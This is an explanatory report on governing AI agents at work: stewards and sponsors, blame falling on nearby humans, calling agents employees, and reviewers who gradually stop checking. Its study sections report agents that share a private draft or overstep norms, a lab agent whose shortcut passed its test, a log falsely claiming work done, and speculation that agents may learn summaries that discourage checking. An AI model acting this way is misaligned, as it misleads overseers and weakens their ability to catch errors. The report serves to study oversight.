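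When a sponsor leaves the company, their agents pass automatically to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. Unless the company has set up notifications, nobody is told, and the agent keeps all its permissions under a sponsor who doesn't know it exists. Microsoft offers three automated tasks, which email the manager, email any co-sponsors and transfer the sponsorship. An administrator has to add them to a workflow, and the governance features need a paid licence.

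Suppose the head of accounts payable resigns. The invoice agent passes to the finance director, who isn't notified, and the agent keeps paying bills of up to $5,000 without approval. If the director also leaves, the agent passes to the chief executive. Each transfer moves the agent to someone more senior, who probably knows less about invoices and has less time for them.

An email is an improvement, but a busy director can ignore it. It would be safer if the agent's authority lapsed unless the new steward accepted it, just as the payroll agent's authority at Terminal 3 lapses when nobody renews its credential. If nobody accepted within a week, the invoice agent could go back to asking before acting. Full review of a reliable agent costs more than it saves, so the finance director would have a reason to find a new steward quickly.

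### What a steward needs

A person can answer for an agent only if they know the task, have enough time, can see the records, and can stop or change the agent without being punished. The EU's AI Act includes a related duty to appoint competent overseers for some high-risk systems. The invoice team can check each condition before asking anyone to take the role.

The head of accounts payable knows the task, or at least knows whom to ask about cartons, but may not be able to see the agent's records. Anyone explaining the carton payment needs to know which documents the agent read, what it concluded, and whose login it used to pay.

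Time is easier to calculate. The team's weekly samples and monthly test together take about 40 hours a month. Reviewers can do most of that work, but the steward has to read the results and act on them. If the company adds this to a full-time job without removing other duties, it has appointed a steward in name only. The usual result, described in Stuff (2026), is that people get involved only after a price looks wrong or a customer complains, which makes them a "safety valve" rather than accountable decision-makers.

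The power to stop the agent is of little use if the invoices then pile up. The steward needs a fallback, such as having the agent ask before it acts, and reviewers with time to approve its requests. The steward also needs a technical owner who must respond to change requests within an agreed time.

Companies are most likely to overlook protection. Suppose the agent pays about 200 invoices a day without review and normally gets 0.5% of them wrong. One morning two suppliers phone to query their payments. The calls may be a coincidence, or the agent's error rate may have jumped to 20%. Reviewing the day's invoices before payment would cost $1,000. If the error rate has jumped, the agent will make 40 errors and the reviewers will catch 32, which saves $12,800. If the agent is working normally, it will make one error, and the review will save $320 on average.

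With these figures, the review is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 5.4%, or one in 18. The steward should therefore order a review in borderline cases, even though 17 out of 18 of those reviews will prove unnecessary. Each false alarm visibly wastes 20 hours of colleagues' time, while the losses from waiting may never be noticed. If the steward's boss complains about the third false alarm, the steward will learn to wait.

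If the company can't meet one of the conditions, it should make the steward responsible for less. A clerk who knows the invoices but can't change the agent can reasonably answer for reporting strange payments promptly, but it would be unfair to make the clerk answer for the agent's error rate.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming a steward is that it mostly gives people someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

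One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Early headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

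Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. They made mistakes, but the control sticks gave neither pilot any feedback about what the other was doing. By then the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer had stopped giving the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

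Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. Elish points to two differences from cases in which operators were blamed. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain.

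The people who took the blame at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 had some control and some warning, so it looked as if they could have prevented the accidents. A sponsor who can disable an agent but can't see its records properly is in much the same position. If the agent makes a large wrong payment, colleagues will ask why the sponsor didn't disable it.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often crumple zones form. The article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, rather than legal liability. The accidents also don't show that a company should name nobody. If the invoice agent overpays and has no steward, the blame may fall on the clerk who typed the instruction. If the company asks someone in advance to be the steward, that person can at least demand the records and time the job needs, or refuse.

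### Employees who explain decisions they did not make

Two recent studies looked for a similar pattern in ordinary workplaces. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) for about 90 minutes each. The researchers found AI in three roles. As an assistant, it advised doctors, who still made the decision and answered for it. As an arbiter, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell the customer. As a manager, it assigned shifts or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

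The bank staff had the worst combination of duties and powers, because they had to explain loan decisions they had little power to influence. One banker said that customers who are refused don't ask the system why: "they're asking me". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All the officer could do was apologize. Two branch managers knew of bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters and would have taken those circumstances into account, but the software gave them little opportunity to say so. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record" and the wider problem an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for outcomes that the AI now decides.

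The "manager" cases help explain why a steward might hesitate to stop an agent. A recruiting director said that the team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves. A steward likewise has to give reasons for stopping the invoice agent, but not for letting it run.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Within each role, almost all the interviewees came from one line of work, so the bankers' frustration may have as much to do with banking as with AI. Lee and colleagues didn't interview the customers or the executives who bought the systems, and they defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based software.

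The other study, *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), followed people for longer and compared a large German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer-goods firm. In each, management had given an AI tool decisions that experts used to make. The experts couldn't easily overrule the tool but still had to present its decisions to others.

At the bank, loan consultants typed in the customer's details and clicked a button. If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons, which often puzzled the consultants. One consultant couldn't see how a customer with an above-average income and no debts had an "unstable financial situation". Many consultants kept the screen turned away and made up explanations that sounded like their own judgement. One said it was convenient to cite new income thresholds, since the customer couldn't know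 any better. Another insisted that a surprised customer must have a bad entry in his credit history. Most customers applied only once in several years and rarely argued, so the consultants never learned how unconvincing their explanations were.

The seed sorters at the plant-breeding company also began by blaming the colour of the seeds for machine decisions they didn't understand. But the supply chain managers they dealt with every week complained that "colour" didn't help them decide where to send a batch. The sorters began to study the machine's images and link the patterns to how the seeds grew. Eventually the managers came to them for advice more often than before, although the sorters still couldn't reverse the machine's decisions.

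The recruiters, by contrast, showed off the AI's scores as objective facts, because senior managers had never much respected their judgement. When the managers asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters spent four months with the developers adding benchmarks to the reports. The approach persuaded the managers, but Mayer and colleagues suspect it will weaken the recruiters' standing in the long run because it hides their contribution.

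The study covers only predictive AI, and the bank and the seed company differ in many ways besides how often people meet. Still, it suggests that making people answer for decisions they don't understand can lead them to give the company false explanations, which are worse than none. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which draws on the researchers' work, describes the same demand on workers to defend decisions they "often do not fully understand". The study also suggests that regular contact with the people who receive the output can teach an expert a good deal, even if the expert has no power over the system. The head of accounts payable might therefore meet the warehouse and a few suppliers every month. These meetings would improve the head's explanations of wrong payments but wouldn't give the head the power to prevent them.

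### One name or the whole system

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that in September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group put this statement to a panel of 29 experts: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous decision-makers when the stakes are high, but thought it might be fine elsewhere.

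Most of the panel thus agreed that an agent can't be held accountable. The statement leaves open whether one person or several should be. The article recommends both. One recommendation is to name a human who is accountable for every decision, because courts, regulators and boards will want someone to hold responsible. The next is to govern the whole system, including its developers, the company that uses it and the people who decided its scope. SmarterArticles points out that a company can name someone far more easily than it can create a working system of shared responsibility. A company may therefore follow the first recommendation and forget the second.

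As a compromise, a company could share the steward's role among several people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* goes further and encourages leaders to build shared narratives instead of assigning blame. Its example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, where those who could be blamed included the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators. A shared account is useful after an accident because people who fear blame hide information, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the agent each day.

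The volunteer's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how sharing stewardship can go wrong. Suppose *n* people jointly sponsor an agent, and late on Friday they all receive a warning about its payments. Looking into it takes one person an evening, which each of them values at *c*. If nobody looks, each loses *b*, which is larger than *c*. A sole steward will look into the warning, but when there are several, each hopes that another will.

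If each person ignores the warning with probability *x*, then someone who stays at home faces an expected loss of *b* × *x*^(*n* − 1), because the harm occurs only if all the others stay at home too. In the symmetric equilibrium this equals *c*, the cost of looking. The chance that nobody looks is then

*x*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If *b* is four times *c*, the chance that nobody acts is about 6% with two sponsors, 18% with five and 21% with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues can phone each other and some are more conscientious than others. In the model, the problem disappears if everyone knows whose turn it is. A group of sponsors in Entra is therefore a sensible way to cover holidays if it has a rota, but a poor one if all its members have the same rights and no particular duties.

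Sharing works better when people answer for different things. In the invoice team, the division might be as follows:

| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| A reviewer approved a $4,000 bill for 450 cartons | The reviewer |
| The weekly samples showed repeated overpayments and the agent carried on | The head of accounts payable, as steward |
| The agent's login could edit bank details despite the rule | The technical owner in IT |
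| Nobody had the time to check the samples | The finance director, who appointed the steward |

This follows both of the panel's recommendations. One named person is responsible for each failure, and responsibility isn't limited to the person nearest the agent. The finance director's line matters most for the crumple zone, because it makes the person who appoints a steward responsible for whether the steward could do the job. Without that line, a steward who asked for reviewers and didn't get them will still be blamed for the missed errors.

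The division is less convincing when a failure falls between two people's duties. Suppose the supplier of the AI model releases a new version. The technical owner installs it and sees no fault, the steward doesn't hear about it, and the agent starts to misread freight charges. Each has done their own part. Elish found a similar gap in aviation, where regulators certified the autopilot as software but nobody certified how it worked with the pilots. The invoice team can close this gap by requiring the owner to tell the steward about every update before it goes live. The steward is then responsible for making sure the team repeats its test. No company will foresee every gap, so some failures will still be nobody's responsibility.

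A company can find some of the gaps in responsibility early by describing half a dozen possible failures to the people involved and asking each person separately who would have to answer for them. If they all name the same person, and that person agrees, the division of responsibility probably works. If the head of accounts payable names IT and IT names the head of accounts payable, the agent should keep asking before it acts until they have settled who is responsible.

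## Choosing whether to treat the agent as a tool or as an employee

An agent with a steward and its own login looks a little like a junior employee, and some companies call it one. They give it a first name, a job title, a human manager and a box on the organisation chart. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) quotes a manager whose company calls its agent Scout and considers it "technically an equivalent peer". What people call the agent doesn't change the software, but it could matter a good deal if it changes how carefully they check the agent's work.

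Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a survey of 1,261 HR and finance managers. Of these managers, 31% said they framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed agents on its org charts.

### BNY's digital employees

The bank BNY had more than 100 "digital employees" by October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). In the bank's terms, an agent performs one specific task, while a digital employee can be a bundle of agents with a login and an email address. Robin Vince, the chief executive, says this lets a digital employee "essentially operate as a human would inside the environment".

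One argument for the arrangement is that a separate login makes the software easier to trace and restrict. Finextra reports that each of BNY's digital employees works in a narrowly defined team so that it can't access too much information.

Another argument is that a job description makes the agent's duties clear. Microsoft describes a digital employee that repairs faulty payment instructions. It validates details such as the country code, corrects the payment and submits it to a person for review. The bank kept this job deliberately small so that people could trust and audit the work. Checks that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and the number of open payment investigations has fallen by nearly 80%. As a supplier, Microsoft has an interest in the story, and these improvements may come more from choosing a suitable task than from giving the agent a job title.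 HR Grapevine (2025) reported that another digital employee finds flaws in code, writes patches and sends them to a manager for approval. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) described BNY and the Singaporean bank DBS as assessing their agents rather than letting them act freely.

Companies also hope that staff will accept an AI colleague more readily than new software. The BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy BCG's research arm, writes that leaders expect a human-like agent to feel less foreign to workers and to signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers. The bank BNY has a slightly different theory, arguing in *AI In the Next Phase* that adoption speeds up when employees build and apply AI themselves. By late 2025, 20,000 of its employees were building agents, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*, and many of the digital employees in payments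 began as ideas from staff.

Most of these benefits don't depend on the word "employee". BNY could call its payment-repair software a service and keep the login, the narrow access and the person who approves each correction. Only the hoped-for easier acceptance and the signal to investors depend on describing the agent as a colleague.

### An experiment that changed only the author's name

Emma Wiles, a professor at Boston University, heard two HR executives say at a conference that treating agents as real employees raised productivity. She tested the claim with Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Matt Kropp of BCG, and they published the results in July 2026 as *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Dunham (2026) reports on the paper in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

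About 1,200 managers, directors and executives took part, all from HR or finance and mostly from the American private sector. Each received five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, that contained planted errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, a second that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the participant, and a third that it was Alex, a human who reported to the participant. The documents were otherwise identical across groups. According to the experiment's registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the researchers also varied the order so that each document appeared in each position equally often and the time limit would not always cut off the same one.

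On average, the name made little difference. Krass, writing about the experiment before the July version appeared, counts 813 reliable responses and describes the differences between the groups as statistically insignificant.

The result was different among the roughly 23% of managers whose organisations already listed agents on their charts. Those who thought they were reviewing ALEX-3's work found about 16% fewer errors than those who thought a tool had done it. According to Wiles's own summary in *Works in Progress*, they also made 44% more requests for someone else to check the work, and placed less of the accountability on themselves and more on the AI. Wiles reports little evidence of any effect in other organisations.

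If the same fall occurred in the invoice team, a careful check would catch about 67% of errors, down from 80%. Reviewers would find about 20 of the 30 weekly errors instead of 24, which would cost the company roughly $1,500 a week. The break-even error rate would rise from 1.6% to 1.9%, because each check would be less likely to catch an error.

Asking for another review can be a reasonable response. If two people each catch 67% of errors independently, together they catch 89%, though at twice the cost. But the second reviewer may assume that the first has already checked carefully. If the second only glances at the invoice and catches 10% of the remaining errors, together they catch about 70%, hardly more than one reviewer alone. Wiles suspects that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". They may also have asked because asking was easy. Krass reports that 98% of the control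 group requested another review when it was free, but only 45% did when they heard it would be costly.

Wiles attributes the result to where people place responsibility. Someone who finds a mistake in their own spreadsheet thinks they made it, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually think Steve made it. One manager told the researchers that when their company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Managers do feel responsible for human subordinates, so the word "employee" can't be the whole explanation. Wiles thinks that with an AI employee, managers expect the blame to fall on the technical team or on the executives who wanted AI employees. This is plausible, but it is still a guess, because the experiment tested whether the name mattered and not why.

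### How far to trust the 16%

The researchers assigned the names at random, so within the subgroup, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work should have been much like those who reviewed the tool's work. A reliable difference between the two groups would be evidence that the name caused it.

The researchers couldn't randomly choose which companies put agents on their organization charts. Companies that do so may have better agents, busier managers or a more relaxed attitude to checking. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding an agent to the chart makes managers careless, or that removing it would make them careful again. Wiles and her colleagues think the employee label matters only where it is credible. A manager who works with Kevin every day may take ALEX-3 seriously, while one who has never heard of an AI employee may ignore the label. That would fit the small average effect, since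 a 16% fall among 23% of managers and no change among the rest averages less than 4%.

Chance could also produce such a pattern. An estimate from 23% of a sample is about twice as uncertain as one from the whole sample. If the subgroup made up the same share of the 813 responses, it contained about 190 people, or just over 60 for each version of the author. Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways, such as by age, sector or company size. If the name had no effect on anyone and they tested ten unrelated subgroups, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

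Researchers usually guard against this by planning the comparison in advance. The public part of the registration lists the three versions of the author and five outcomes, but it doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose the subgroup before they saw the data. Another experiment that recruited only managers with agents on their organisation charts would settle much of the doubt.

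Some accounts make the finding sound broader than it is. BCG's summary of the article by Kropp and colleagues, which used the same experiment, reports that reviewers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't limit this result to the subgroup. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that people who reviewed the AI employee's document found fewer errors. A company with no agents on its org chart has little reason to expect reviewers to find fewer errors just because it calls an agent an employee.

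Krass also reports that the employee label didn't increase adoption in the experiment, even though higher adoption was one of the main reasons for using it. One manager warned that putting AI on the organisation chart would make people feel easily replaceable.

### A teammate that did not know the unwritten rules

Unlike ALEX-3, which was only a name on some documents, the agent in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) took part in the daily work of teams at Google. The agent, called Team Agent, had its own account and joined the teams' chats, shared documents and bug trackers. It could act without being asked, for example by reporting a bug or scheduling a meeting. Its developers instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. More than 20 teams used it over five months. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams and deliberately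 included both enthusiasts and critics.

Some of the paper's authors built Team Agent, which could have made the findings too favourable. The researchers who ran the interviews joined only after the agent was in use. They chose the participants, designed the study and analysed the results without the developers, who saw only the conclusions and anonymised quotations. The developers reviewed the finished paper and contributed to the technical description. Both groups still worked for the same company, but many of the findings are unflattering.

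The agent was useful at times. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the author's technical lead then approved it. It also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move their conversation elsewhere.

Much of the trouble came from rules that nobody had written down. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it quoted old notes as settled policy. It left comments about "contradictions" between different versions of the same document, and a team of developers spent part of a morning dealing with them. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When a colleague asked how someone's poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which its author hadn't wanted anyone to see. The agent had permission to open the file, and nobody had told it that this didn't include permission to share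 it.

The agent also changed how people behaved towards each other. When it offered to arrange a meeting during a lively debate, somebody had to decline the offer, which neither side had wanted. One interviewee described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues saw the agent reply to a request for help and assumed that the problem was being handled, though the agent wasn't helping. The managers in Wiles's subgroup may have made a similar assumption when they left the checking to someone else.

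People disagreed about what Team Agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". Another user insisted, "My teammates are humans". When an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask for such feedback in private, and a colleague concluded that it had feelings. Others found its jokes and emojis insincere, or called it a "talkative intern". Some wanted it to challenge their decisions, while others disliked any instruction from software. It was also unclear who was in charge of it. One user compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do, which is a good reason to have a steward.

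Many interviewees wanted the agent to earn its autonomy. One complained, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another pointed out that teams give a junior employee easy tasks first, and harder ones only after the easy ones go well. Some teams did this with Team Agent by restricting it to low-risk work in their own chats. People remembered the agent's early mistakes. One user learned not to trust it and began to ignore it, while another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

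This is close to granting each level of authority only after suitable checks, but comparing the agent to a new employee can be misleading. A person who is excellent at debugging usually also knows not to bother a vice president 16 times. Team Agent could be very good at debugging but hopeless at that kind of judgment, so its success at easy tasks was a poor guide to the rest of its work. Users also couldn't always tell whether it had learned anything. When one user asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but the user didn't know whether or where it had stored the instruction.

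How the agent was introduced also mattered. People who felt they had chosen to experiment with it forgave its mistakes, while one person who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented even its attempts to help. This fits BNY's emphasis on letting staff build their own agents, and suggests that a company may gain more acceptance by offering people a choice than by giving the agent a personality.

The study drew on 17 interviews at one technology company, 11 of them with software engineers, so it can't show how often such problems occur. It relied on what people remembered and felt, and didn't measure changes in their work. It also had no comparison group with a less sociable agent, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from the friendly persona. For example, a program with the same access but no persona could also have shared the poster.

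### A login without a job title

Qadri and colleagues consider the choice between "tool" and "teammate" too simple. They point out that a traditional tool waits for a person to start it, whereas Team Agent acted without being prompted. Calling it a teammate, however, suggests it cares about its reputation and understands when to keep quiet. They recommend giving agents their own kind of permissions, marking their actions clearly and making those actions easy to reverse.

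A company can follow this advice by separating the agent's identity in its computer systems from the way it describes the agent to staff. The access system needs to know exactly which agent is acting, but a reviewer doesn't need to think of it as a colleague. For the invoice team, the result might look like this:

| Where the agent appears | What the company puts there |
|---|---|
| Access system | A separate identity called "invoice-processing-01", with its steward recorded as sponsor |
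| Permissions | Only the files and actions the task needs, even if a clerk in the same team has more |
| Payment log | The agent's identity, and the name of anyone who approved the payment |
| Review screen | "Software prepared this payment. Please check it against the order and the receipt." |
| Organisation chart | The head of accounts payable, with the agent listed among the systems they answer for |

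The evidence for changing the wording on the review screen is modest, but the change is easy to make. If the subgroup result is right and applies to the invoice team, calling the agent an employee would cost about $1,500 a week in missed errors. If the result was a fluke, the team loses very little by using a duller name, especially since the employee label didn't increase adoption in the experiment. Wording alone won't keep reviewers attentive, since people also tend to check less carefully after a long run of correct invoices.

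No study here tested this exact combination. Staff may nickname the agent anyway, and Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* notes that everyday words such as "assistant" and "agent" already encourage people to think of software as human. A nickname in the team chat probably does little harm if the official records stay clear. Wiles, too, wants every agent to have a named owner.

The company also has to avoid making the agent sound more passive than it is. A clerk who hears that the team has a new "invoice tool" may expect it to wait for instructions, and may email a supplier about the missing 50 cartons without knowing that the agent wrote to the same supplier an hour earlier. When the agent starts work, the steward should give everyone on the team a short list of what it does without asking, such as requesting credit notes and holding invoices that don't match.

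## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

When an agent needs a person's approval to make a payment, the company relies on that person to catch the agent's mistakes. But reviewers who start out careful may end up approving almost everything, even though no one decided that they should.

### The four parts of a review

A reviewer works out what the agent should have done, inspects the result and the steps that led to it, and then approves, corrects or rejects the work. For the carton invoice, the agent should pay for the cartons that arrived. The result is a proposed payment of $3,600, and the steps include opening the goods receipt and finding that it shows 450 cartons.

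Checking only the result can miss a faulty method. If the agent never opens the goods receipts and pays whenever the invoice matches the order, it will still pay the right amount for every complete delivery, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong for weeks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a similar case in a biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they inspected the agent's steps.

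All four parts get harder as agents work longer and produce more. A long task involves more choices that the instruction didn't cover, so the reviewer has to guess what the person who wrote the instruction would have wanted. There are more results to inspect, and the record of steps can become very long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, over 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The decision also gets harder, because sending the work back means reviewing it again, including anything else the agent changed.

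A better display of an agent's work helps reviewers less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent that used a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the basket contained only two. The researchers eventually designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final answers were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

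*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that confidence was a poor guide. In its experiment, 36 people each did six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. When they missed one, they usually still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Frequent users of agents did no better than infrequent users, but skilled programmers did better than beginners.

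### How 400 reviewers changed

The experiment lasted one session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records of software projects to study how reviewers change over months. It looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone reviews before they take effect, submitted by AI agents between January and July 2025. The sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

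The researchers put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving the change or formally requesting corrections. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

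Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

Two of the researchers reanalyzed the data with a new colleague and confirmed the rise in approvals (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*). They reported that the figures for tenths come from the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, not from all 400. They also found that although reviewers wrote fewer comments, those comments were about as specific and as varied in wording as before.

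Perhaps the agents simply got better, since their makers updated them during those months. Yu, Jia and colleagues note that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, and that the proposed changes didn't get smaller. But the people who give agents their tasks also gain experience. If they learn which tasks suit an agent and how to word the instructions, the code will improve at the same time as the reviewers gain experience.

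Reviewers may also have learned, correctly, that they could trust the agents. The researchers doubt this because they expect a reviewer with justified trust to approve more but inspect as closely as before. That argument is unconvincing because someone who rightly believes that errors have become rarer has good reason to spend less time looking for them, as the break-even error rate implies. Better code also leaves less to comment on.

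The other two explanations are workload and habit. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog, though it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. Yu, Jia and colleagues think busy reviewers most likely got into the habit of approving.

The data don't measure code quality, so they can't show how well the reviewers did their job. The extra approvals were justified if the share of faulty changes fell enough, but if that share stayed the same, reviewers were probably letting more faults through. The comparison with human-written code doesn't help much, since people may have kept the harder tasks as agents took over the easy ones. A better study would follow the approved changes and count how many later needed repair.

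### The shortcuts developers take

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee their agents. Most were very experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

Developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, but they reviewed the result afterwards, more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of important software, because colleagues would expect them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

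Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in these reviews. Developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They accepted code that passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

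They took these shortcuts because there was too much code to read and they hadn't written it. One developer compared reading it to reading somebody else's handwriting. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but some are much safer than others. Tests are a reasonable substitute for reading if someone has checked the tests. A good plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out. Reviewers who trust an agent more in an unfamiliar subject check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. The invoice team would be doing the equivalent of trusting the plan if it read "matches order and receipt" in the agent's summary and didn't open the receipt.

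The study can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who supervise longer tasks may behave differently.

### Whether agents push people out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the person gets tired and stops reading the requests. Because the agent does the task, the person also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. A more reliable agent makes this worse, because the person steps in less often and is less prepared when it matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

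Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. They give no evidence that this has happened.

Passi and Singh reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person needs in order to step in. They find that the person needs roughly what a steward needs, which is knowledge of the agent, a view of its work and the power to direct it. Software makers tend to provide a pause button or an approval request because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, but a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh therefore want companies to give reviewers time and training as well, and to keep some deliberate friction in the process. Passi also co-wrote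 the interview study and the paper with Mitchell, so the agreement among these three works is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

One could reply that people who check less are often behaving sensibly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose members review AI drafts while other work waits. A reviewer first glances at a draft and estimates the chance that it contains an error. A closer check is worthwhile only if that chance is above

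*θ* / (*κ* × *K*),

where *K* is the loss from a missed error, *κ* measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and *θ* is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. When the queue grows, *θ* rises and the reviewer should let more drafts through. No laziness or bias is involved.

The invoice team's break-even error rate also rises with the cost of a check. It is about 1.6% when a check costs $5. If a backlog builds up and each check also causes $5 in late fees by delaying other invoices, the cost doubles and the break-even rate rises to about 3.1%. The agent gets 3% of invoices wrong, which is now below the break-even rate, so a reviewer who did the arithmetic would stop checking altogether.

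This is a good defence of the reviewer but not of the company, which could have hired more reviewers or slowed the agent down. Bartolucci and Vivo also note that busy periods, such as the end of a quarter, often bring riskier work, so people check least when the work most needs it. A reviewer who stops checking also no longer finds out how often the agent is wrong.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agent-written code is already a formality, can't keep up with the volume and should be abandoned. Even if this is right about code, it may not apply to invoices. *The Checking Problem* (2026) distinguishes work such as copying fields from documents, where checking takes much less time than doing the task and full review can be worthwhile, from work that depends on judgement, where checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

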